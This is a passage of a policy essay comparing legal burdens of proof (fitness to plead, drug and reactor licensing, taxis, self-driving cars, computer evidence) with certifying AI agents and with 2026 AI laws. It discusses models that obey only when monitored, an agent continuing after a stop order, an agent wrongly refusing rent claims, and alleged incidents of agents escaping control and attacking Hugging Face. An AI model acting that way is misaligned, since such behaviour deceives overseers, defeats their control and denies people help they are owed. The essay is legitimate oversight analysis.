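Fitness to plead concerns only capacity, whereas an oversight-readiness standard also concerns disposition, meaning what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. English courts once made a similar distinction when they asked whether a silent prisoner was mute "of malice" (unwilling to speak) or "by the visitation of God" (unable to).

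*Mute by Visitation of God, Competency to Stand Trial* (2024) disputes the common view among historians that fitness to plead originated in that question. Matthew Hale discussed silent prisoners and mad ones in separate volumes, and courts tried some people who were mute by visitation, although Brown's history suggests that such people were always excused. In *Rex v Pritchard*, the judge had a jury sworn separately on muteness, ability to plead and intellect. A certifier could similarly make separate findings on what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

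Juries could not always tell inability from unwillingness. In 1787 Elizabeth Steel, charged with grand larceny, told the clerk who read out the charge, "You know I cannot hear", yet the court found her mute by visitation. The judges ruled that she could be tried if she could understand and use signs, and she was convicted.

Parliament eventually made the reason for a prisoner's silence much less important. Under an Act of 1772, prisoners who were mute of malice were convicted automatically. Judges disliked convicting people in capital cases without hearing the evidence, and an Act of 1827 had courts enter a plea of not guilty instead and proceed with the trial. After that, a trial no longer depended on the prisoner's agreement.

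A developer can sometimes make an agent's disposition matter less in the same way. If staff can cut off the agent's access to the payments system from outside, its willingness to obey an order to stop is less important. Truthful reporting is harder to do without, because if the agent's reports can't be trusted, somebody has to check them against another source.

Where a model's disposition still matters, good behaviour is ambiguous evidence of it. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, imagine two models that give the same outputs in the same situations. One follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them when monitored but disregards them if it infers that the evaluator is inattentive. Nobody can distinguish the two models by those outputs alone. *Affirmative safety* suggests testing whether a developer's tools for examining a model's internal workings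 can distinguish them, perhaps using 100 models of which an unknown number are deceptive.

They also want developers to bear the burden of proof, a principle they call affirmative safety. A developer would have to show a regulator that each serious risk was below a set threshold. Their illustrative threshold for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

A defendant who cheats on a fitness assessment pretends to lack an ability, as the prosecution accused Podola of doing. A deceptive model would pretend to have a good disposition, which may be harder to expose. The justices in *Cooper* thought few people could keep up a pretence for long under professional care, but a model does not get tired. An outsider such as the tenants' charity has little chance of detecting such a pretence, so the case for putting the burden on the developer is stronger for oversight-readiness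 than for competence.

### One task, with help available

The Law Commission wants courts to ask whether a defendant can take part in the actual proceedings, rather than in trials generally. One of its examples is F, who has autism and a mild to moderate learning disability. He faces a simple theft charge based on what a store detective saw, and robbery charges that depend on complicated forensic and telephone evidence. A court could find him fit for the theft trial and unfit for the robbery trial. In the example, he is fined for the theft and receives a supervision order after the court finds the robbery allegations proved.

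A certifier could likewise approve an agent for rent claims without approving it for disability claims, which depend on medical evidence. The Commission expects experts' reports to remain useful in later cases, since they mostly describe a defendant's abilities, but thinks courts would usually need an update. Test results for the rent agent might similarly support an application to use it elsewhere, but should not replace that application.

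The Commission would also have courts take account of any help available to the defendant, as they already should under *Walls*. This might be frequent breaks, a lawyer, or an intermediary, a specialist who helps the defendant and the court understand each other. The practice is older than the Pritchard criteria. In 1773 a court tried Thomas Jones, who was mute by visitation, with the help of Fanny Lazarus, who could communicate with him by signs. (It convicted him of larceny and sentenced him to transportation to the colonies.)

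For an AI agent, the equivalent is the set of safeguards that are available around it in practice. Suppose the rent agent refuses 80,000 of its 200,000 claims, and a member of staff can review ten refusals a day, or 2,200 a year. The department then needs 37 reviewers to check them all. If it has only five, the certifier should assess the agent on the assumption that most refusals will go unchecked. If the department starts with 37 and later dismisses most of them, it needs a new decision from the certifier.

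Part of the Commission's test suits defendants better than AI systems. The Commission decided not to require judges to consider how serious the outcome of a trial might be, partly because, as Lord Bingham had observed, a fair trial is just as important when the charge is minor. Whoever certifies an AI system has to consider seriousness, because a mistake about someone's rent does far more harm than a mistake in sorting the department's post.

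The Commission would also have judges consider a defendant's abilities together, so that strength in one could make up for weakness in another. The Pritchard approach, which makes every ability essential, is safer for judging oversight-readiness. An agent that carries on after an order to stop should fail, even if it reports truthfully and accepts every correction.

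## Who proves fitness for drugs, reactors, drivers and computers

Regulators must often decide whether someone may start a dangerous activity before anyone knows how it will turn out. Wasil and colleagues note that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the developer or manufacturer must show that the risks are acceptable. American drug approval, British nuclear licensing, English taxi licensing and Britain's new law on self-driving vehicles all initially place the burden of proof on the applicant, but they differ in how sure the regulator must be and who must prove what later. English criminal courts do the reverse with computers by presuming that they work.

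### New drugs in the United States

Until 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new drug had to send evidence of its safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator. If the FDA did not object, normally within 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1960 a firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety too weak and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. In other countries thalidomide caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies.

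In 1962 Congress reversed the default. A company now has to wait for the FDA's approval and show that its drug is effective as well as safe. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA must refuse a drug if that evidence is missing or if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, so inconclusive evidence counts against the company.

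For decades the FDA normally took "substantial evidence", a standard not stated as a probability, to mean two successful trials. A useless drug would succeed by luck in one such trial about once in 40 attempts, and in both about once in 1,600. A 1997 statute lets the FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

How confident a successful trial should make us depends on how many of the drugs that reach trials work. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten works, and that a drug that works succeeds in a trial 90 per cent of the time. After one success the drug is 80 per cent likely to work, and after two it is more than 99 per cent likely. A second success can therefore raise the level of proof from something like "clear and convincing evidence" to something like the criminal standard.

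To withdraw an approved drug, the FDA has to point to new evidence and offer the company a hearing, but the company must still show that the drug works. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. The maker had the burden of proof, but it benefited from the drug staying on the market throughout the dispute.

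### Nuclear reactors in Britain

Nobody may run a nuclear power station in Britain without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The licence requires the operator to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. The operator also needs the regulator's permission for major steps, such as restarting a reactor after some inspections.

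The operator must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer prosecuted for doing too little must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Criminal law seldom puts such a burden on a defendant, but the Court of Appeal accepted this one in 2002, partly because employers choose to run their businesses and should know what precautions they took. This reasoning is close to the argument that an AI developer should prove fitness because it holds the evidence.

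The regulator also compares the safety case with numerical targets. The chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and the aim is 1 in 10 million. According to Wasil and colleagues, American designers must show that they expect damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years. No operator could establish figures this low from a reactor's operating record, so the safety case has to rely mainly on engineering analysis.

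In 2018 EDF shut down a reactor it operated at Hunterston B in Scotland for inspection and found more cracks in the graphite core than the safety case allowed. Cracks can distort the channels that the control rods must enter to shut the reactor down. The reactor stayed off until August 2020, when the regulator accepted a revised safety case and permitted about six months of operation. Before the cracks appeared and throughout the shutdown, EDF had to show that the reactor was safe, without anyone else having to prove that it was dangerous.

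### Taxi drivers in England

In most of England outside London, the Local Government (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1976 forbids a council from licensing a taxi or minicab driver unless it is satisfied that the applicant is "a fit and proper person". The applicant therefore has to satisfy the council, which must then grant the licence if the applicant also meets the other conditions.

Under government guidance from 2020, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and an official who is "50/50" about an applicant should refuse the licence. The evidence need not be good enough for a criminal court. In *McCool v Rushcliffe Borough Council* (1998), the High Court upheld the refusal of a licence to a man accused of indecently assaulting a passenger, although no jury had convicted him. The council could consider second-hand reports of what the passenger had said.

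A driver who already holds a licence does not have to prove fitness again from the beginning to keep it. Under section 61 of the 1976 Act, the council needs a ground to suspend, revoke or refuse to renew the licence, which can be certain offences committed since it was granted or "any other reasonable cause". In *Muck It* (2005), the Court of Appeal explicitly distinguished between granting and revoking a haulage firm's licence. A firm that wants a licence must satisfy the regulator that it is of good repute, but the regulator must be satisfied that a firm has lost its good repute before revoking its licence on that ground.

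The 2020 guidance on taxis blurs the distinction by applying its 50/50 rule to existing drivers as well as applicants. A council could argue that serious doubt about a driver is a reasonable cause to revoke a licence. But if evenly balanced doubt were always enough, section 61 would give existing drivers little more protection than new applicants have. On appeal, the driver usually has to persuade the magistrates that the council was wrong. The council can also make a revocation take effect immediately if public safety requires it, so the driver may be out of work before a court hears the case.

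An existing driver has some claim to better treatment than an applicant. The council has a record of how the driver behaves with passengers, and the driver may have borrowed money for a car.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the closest English example of certifying a machine to act. It lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise vehicles to drive themselves on public roads with no human monitoring them. A vehicle must pass the Act's self-driving test. Its maker must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally.

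The minister must publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle drives "safely". The principles must be framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads will be safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles. Most are competence standards, such as predicting hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with pedestrians. Others are closer to oversight-readiness, such as responding to instructions from the emergency services and self-driving only within the limits of the vehicle's design.

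The Department chose "careful and competent" as the minimum standard and rejected anything higher. It argues that this standard is already above that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A higher standard would go beyond the one in a draft United Nations regulation and delay vehicles that could save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

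Nobody has defined "careful and competent" precisely. The Dutch vehicle authority has considered comparing vehicles with drivers good enough to train as driving examiners. British officials have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human candidates. So a vehicle would take something like a driving test, with extra evidence from simulations and test tracks.

The Department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle met the target, and that collision figures would arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. It infers instead that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is open to doubt because the Department expects the vehicles to differ from human drivers and to bring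 new risks. A vehicle could pass every exercise an examiner would think of and still fail at something no human finds difficult. The minister must therefore report every year on how authorised vehicles have performed.

Waymo, an American operator, reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. The Department cites this figure but points out that it comes from one company in another country. The comparison is also mostly with ordinary drivers, whereas the British standard is a careful and competent driver.

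The company must supply the evidence. Under the draft United Nations regulation, which Britain favours following, the company would need a safety management system and a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they require, and so imposes a duty of disclosure that a developer otherwise lacks.

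The draft principles do not state how sure the minister must be that a vehicle passes. If the evidence is inconclusive, the vehicle presumably stays unauthorised, since the minister could not conclude that it drives safely. In June 2026 the Department had not yet consulted on the details of the authorisation process. Comments on the principles close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers expect the full framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*, 2026). An earlier Act of 2018 allowed ministers to list vehicles as automated, but they had not listed any by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

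### Computers in English criminal trials

English judges have long presumed that ordinary devices, such as speedometers and traffic lights, are working unless there is evidence otherwise. For a time Parliament treated computers differently. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected the output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

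The duty was not very demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for the till records used against a shoplifter. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section did nothing about the most common mistakes, which people make when entering data, and that increasingly complex systems made compliance harder. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the old presumption about machines then covered computers too.

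The presumption can be rebutted. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was. In theory, the defendant has only an evidential burden. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the defendant is unlikely to have the evidence to meet it without access to the system.

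The Post Office's Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, recorded the accounts of local branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to explain any money that Horizon showed as missing, but Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

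The presumption's role in causing these convictions is less clear than campaigners suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its author, a journalist, knew of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office for failing to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. The court also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Academics at Probable Futures still argue that the burden should move to prosecutors and software developers, because the subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption.

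Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence about Horizon for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Misra. A similar statement from the company might have satisfied section 69. Misra needed the records of known errors and an expert with enough access to test the system.

A presumption can be correct almost all the time and still mislead a court. Imagine a system that produces 120,000 branch accounts a year and wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 1,000. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it creates 120 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 120, half the shortfalls investigators see are computer errors. The cases that reach court come from those 240 accounts, so a jury can infer very little about any of them from the system's overall accuracy.

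Horizon also shows a weakness in Judge Weeramantry's two-stage rule from the French nuclear tests case. Under that rule, an objector must first show a reasonable possibility of danger, and the other party must then prove safety. The presumption about computers has the same structure, and it failed because the subpostmasters could not get past the first stage. A certifier who used this rule for the rent agents would have to give the tenants' charity access to error logs and test results before asking it for evidence of a fault.

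### The government's response to Horizon

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption. The Ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. The consultation closed that April, and in September 2026 the government's page still showed no outcome.

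In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed using the Victims and Courts Bill to restore section 69. In March she offered a narrower amendment, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Conservative and Liberal Democrat speakers supported the change, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India were stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt". He understood that the minister preferred to act through court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, as Parallel Parliament records.

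The main objection to abolishing the presumption is the number of cases it would affect. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes the government's argument from 2024 that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so common, legal control of it is all the more important. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) also warned of "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer was working.

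The objection is strong against a rule like the old section 69 but much weaker against the March amendment, which would have required proof only when someone raised a reasonable challenge.

The committee approved limited changes about second-hand evidence from computers, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. But the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, did not change the part on second-hand evidence. So the presumption remained in place after both the consultation and the bill.

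### Starting an activity and stopping it

| Regime | Who must show what | How surely | If the evidence is inconclusive | Later withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, United States | The maker must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective | Substantial evidence | No approval | The FDA produces new evidence, but the maker must still show effectiveness |
| Reactors, Britain | The operator must show the regulator that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | No single probability | No permission | The operator must keep the safety case valid |
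| Taxi drivers, England | The applicant must satisfy the council of fitness | Balance of probabilities | No licence | The council needs reasonable cause |
| Self-driving vehicles, Britain | The company must show that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Not stated in the draft principles | Presumably no authorisation | Detailed rules still to come |
| Computer evidence, England | The challenger must show that the computer may have failed, and the other side must then prove that it worked | Some evidence at first | The court treats the computer as reliable | Not applicable |

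In all four licensing regimes, the applicant must justify starting the activity. This fits the Scottish reasoning behind *Podola*, since the applicant is asking for a change. The regimes differ once the activity is under way, when a taxi driver has more protection than a nuclear operator.

The presumption about computers governs only what a court may infer from a machine's output, and does not authorise anyone to use the machine. But in practice, Horizon did not need an independent certifier's approval either before it began recording subpostmasters' debts or before its records were used in court.

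### What these rules cost

Critics of drug regulation argue that patients die waiting for makers to meet the burden of proof. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had more than halved after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The law probably does not explain the whole fall, because new drugs also became scarcer in Britain. But American patients did wait years longer than British ones for certain heart drugs.

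Officials may also be too cautious because approving a harmful drug attracts more attention than delaying a good one. Journalists can interview people injured by a drug the FDA approved, but patients who die because a good drug is late usually never find out that it could have helped them. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception, since they knew which drugs were in trials and organised protests to get them. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, with full proof to follow. Makena, which came to market this way, shows the drawback of approving drugs before the proof is complete.

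A taskforce appointed by the British government made the same complaint about nuclear power in 2025, reporting that overcautious and complicated regulation had helped to make nuclear projects in Britain exceptionally expensive. If self-driving vehicles prove as safe in Britain as Waymo's record suggests, each year of delay will also mean injuries that the vehicles would have prevented.

### Why common practice is weak evidence

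All four regimes put the burden on the applicant, but legislators created them for activities they already considered dangerous, often after a disaster such as thalidomide. Companies can sell most things, including kitchen knives and nearly all software, without first proving anything to a regulator. The regimes therefore show how legislators treat an activity after deciding that it needs a licence, but not whether a particular AI system should need one.

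No one has tested the two rules side by side on the same activity, either. The closest comparison is between drugs and dietary supplements, both of which the FDA regulates. Under a 1994 American law, the makers of most supplements need no approval, and the government must prove that a product is unsafe before a court will condemn it. The FDA proposed limits in 1997 on ephedra, a herbal stimulant popular in slimming pills, but did not ban it until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

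To sell the same stimulant as a new drug, a company would have had to run trials first. Applying that rule to supplements might have prevented some of those deaths, but it would also have kept many harmless vitamins off the shelves. Those two effects alone did not decide the rule Congress chose for supplements, since manufacturers and their customers had campaigned hard against stricter control.

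## Who has to prove what under AI law in 2026

In 2026, a developer can usually release an AI system without first persuading an official that it is fit, and the authorities have to act later if they think it isn't. Most AI law is therefore closer to the American rules for dietary supplements than to those for new drugs. We can sort AI laws by whether they let a system go into use when nobody has proved anything.

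### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to making developers prove fitness. It classes some uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. These benefits include help with housing, so the rent agents from Alder and Birch would be high-risk if a department in an EU country wanted to use them.

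Before selling its agent there, Birch would have to assess the risks, test the agent, reduce the risks it found and document all this. It would also have to design the agent so that staff could oversee and interrupt it, for example with a stop button. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Birch would have to test the agent against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it had chosen in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

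For most uses on the list, the company also decides whether it has proved that its system complies with the Act. Birch's own staff would check its documents and procedures, sign a declaration of compliance, and register the agent in an EU database. No outsider would have to examine the agent first. Independent bodies assess only some systems, such as many medical devices that contain AI and certain biometric systems whose makers have not followed official technical standards.

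Birch therefore bears the legal burden but also certifies its own agent. If it sells the agent without proving anything, it breaks the law, but probably nobody will stop the sale. A national authority can investigate later if it has reason to think the agent is dangerous, and Birch must then produce documents showing that the agent complies. This is close to Judge Weeramantry's two stages, except that the agent is already deciding claims when the first stage begins.

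The Act backs these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether these fines make Birch test properly depends on how likely an investigation is. Suppose thorough testing costs €1 million and the authorities investigate one provider in 20. The expected cost of a €15 million fine is then €750,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip the testing.

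None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties. Those for listed uses such as benefits now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Until then, a department could use Birch's agent without any of the assessment described above. Most systems that reach the market before the deadline will also be exempt afterwards unless their makers significantly change the design, which gives some companies a reason to release early. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if they are released before the deadline.

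### The most capable general models in the European Union

Separate duties cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission, the EU's executive body, can reject arguments that are not well supported. The strict rules therefore apply by default to a model above that threshold, whereas a defendant goes to an ordinary trial unless someone proves them unfit to plead.

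Under those rules a maker must evaluate its model and reduce the systemic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, notes that the Act does not require outside evaluation. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. A company that signs it decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and releases a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for error. It must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already known to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. By the time of release, it must give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision.

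The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company with a weak argument can still release its model. But because the company holds the evidence, it helps that officials receive its reasoning at the start and do not have to work out what to ask for after an accident. A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the maker to reduce the risk, and where necessary it can have the model restricted or withdrawn. The EU lets these models onto the market without approval, but removing one takes much less proof than finding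 a defendant unfit to plead in an English court, even when unfitness need only be proved on the balance of probabilities.

### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. As CSIS describes them, these laws require a developer to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks of its models and take measures against catastrophe. Developers must also report serious incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Catastrophe means more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the law, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that wrongly refused 8,000 rent claims would fall far below these thresholds.

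The states have disagreed most about whether to require outside checks. Illinois requires an independent evaluation. New York's bill originally did too, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law, so a Californian developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The state has to prove only that the company broke a promise, which is much easier than proving a model unfit, but a company can promise very little. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from or working around its own safety commitments over the past two years. According to ARI,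 no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. If that is right, even a bad result from Illinois's compulsory evaluation would not by itself keep a model off the market.

Stronger rules have failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this "kill switch" requirement. In September 2026, senators negotiated a bill that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection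 then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### The restrictions of June 2026

The US federal government came closest to requiring proof of safety in the spring of 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, as saying officials were considering a process for releasing such models "after they've been proven safe". But the executive order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government access to their models before release.

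On 12 June the government nevertheless ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). ARI reports that the government also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, and calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme.

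Applicants for a licence ordinarily know what they have to show and who will decide, but this licence was unusual because the government did not publish its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* could report only the company's description of the order, as an export control measure citing "national security authorities". Anthropic thought the order might come from a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a statement in which the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out the process.

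In practice, Anthropic bore the burden of proof. On the reasoning in *Podola*, the government should have had to justify its position, because the models were already in use and it was the party asking for a change. Instead the models went offline at once, and Anthropic had to persuade officials to relent. The public record does not show what Anthropic had to prove. If the order had required, for example, that Fable 5 refuse at least 9,999 of every 10,000 requests to attack a computer, Anthropic could have run the test and published the result. Without a criterion, no one could tell whether the company had done enough.

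The order may have been about keeping a valuable ability from other countries rather than about fitness. It looks that way because the ban applied only to foreigners, and a model that helps criminals break into computers is dangerous in American hands too. The GPT-5.6 case is different because the government made a request, which has no legal force. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it might not have felt free to after watching Anthropic lose two models.

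The need for speed is the best defence of what the government did. If officials had good evidence that attackers were about to exploit a model, it would have been foolish to wait for a hearing. But urgency justifies only the first few days. An English taxi driver who loses a licence overnight can appeal to magistrates. If the order rested on the main American export control statute, Anthropic had much less protection, because that statute excludes most decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

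### The White House Accord

In September the government returned to voluntary measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

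The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Neither date is a deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

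This kind of audit tests the company's controls, not the system's fitness. If an auditor found that Birch's monitoring detected every wrong refusal within a day, the controls would pass, but the agent might still be refusing thousands of tenants who should get help. The auditor's independence is also uncertain, because the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. ARI argue that a private market in independent assurance does not yet exist and that the government should do the checking until it does. If they are right, the companies will have trouble finding a suitable auditor by the end of the year.

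### Britain

British law does not generally require organisations to get approval before deploying an AI system. Medical devices and self-driving vehicles need approval, but a department could use Birch's rent agent without it. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but no such Act appears to have followed. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI Authority and require developers to let accredited auditors examine their systems. The first bill fell because of the 2024 election, and the 2025 version does not appear to have passed.

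Public bodies still have to check some things about the AI systems they use. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a civil liberties campaigner challenged the police's use of facial recognition cameras in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal found no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but held that the police had broken their equality duty because they had never tried to find out whether it was. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The police could not rely on the lack of evidence, so on this one point an English court put the burden on the organisation that deployed the system. But the ruling depended on a claimant willing to go to court, and by then the police had been using the cameras for years.

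| Rule | What a developer must do before release | If nobody proves the system fit |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Assess its own system in most cases and declare that it complies | Release is illegal, but usually nobody checks first |
| EU, most capable general models | Assess and reduce the risks, and report to the AI Office if it has signed the code | Release breaks the maker's duties but needs no approval |
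| California and New York | Publish a safety framework and assess the risks | The model goes into use |
| Illinois | The same, with an outside evaluation | The model apparently goes into use after the evaluation |
| US order of June 2026 | Satisfy officials, on criteria that nobody published | The models stay offline |
| White House Accord | Nothing by law, though signatories promise controls and audits | The model goes into use |
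| Britain, outside licensed sectors | Nothing in general | The system goes into use |

### Proof after harm

When a system goes into use without proof of fitness, the question of proof usually comes up again after something has gone wrong, and whoever complains then bears the burden. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by the company's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

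California has to prove its allegations against OpenAI, generally on the balance of probabilities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the state relies on two old and broad areas of law. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a whole community shares. The state does not have to show that any model failed a standard of fitness. It could win part of the case by showing that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive people.

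Even that may be hard without the company's records. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports its spokesman's response that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

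A lawsuit gives the state stronger powers to obtain documents, so the party with the burden of proof will not have to rely on press releases. But those powers come months after the attack, and a judgment may take years.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for them. If it counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement, the total could be very large. California also wants the company's profits from the alleged violations and an order to change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

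The agents in this case came from models that OpenAI had not released. A certifier that reviewed only deployed models would not have examined them, so even a perfect rule about who must prove a product fit would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's internal safety cases, which it introduced later in the year, are partly meant to cover the period before release.

### Affirmative safety

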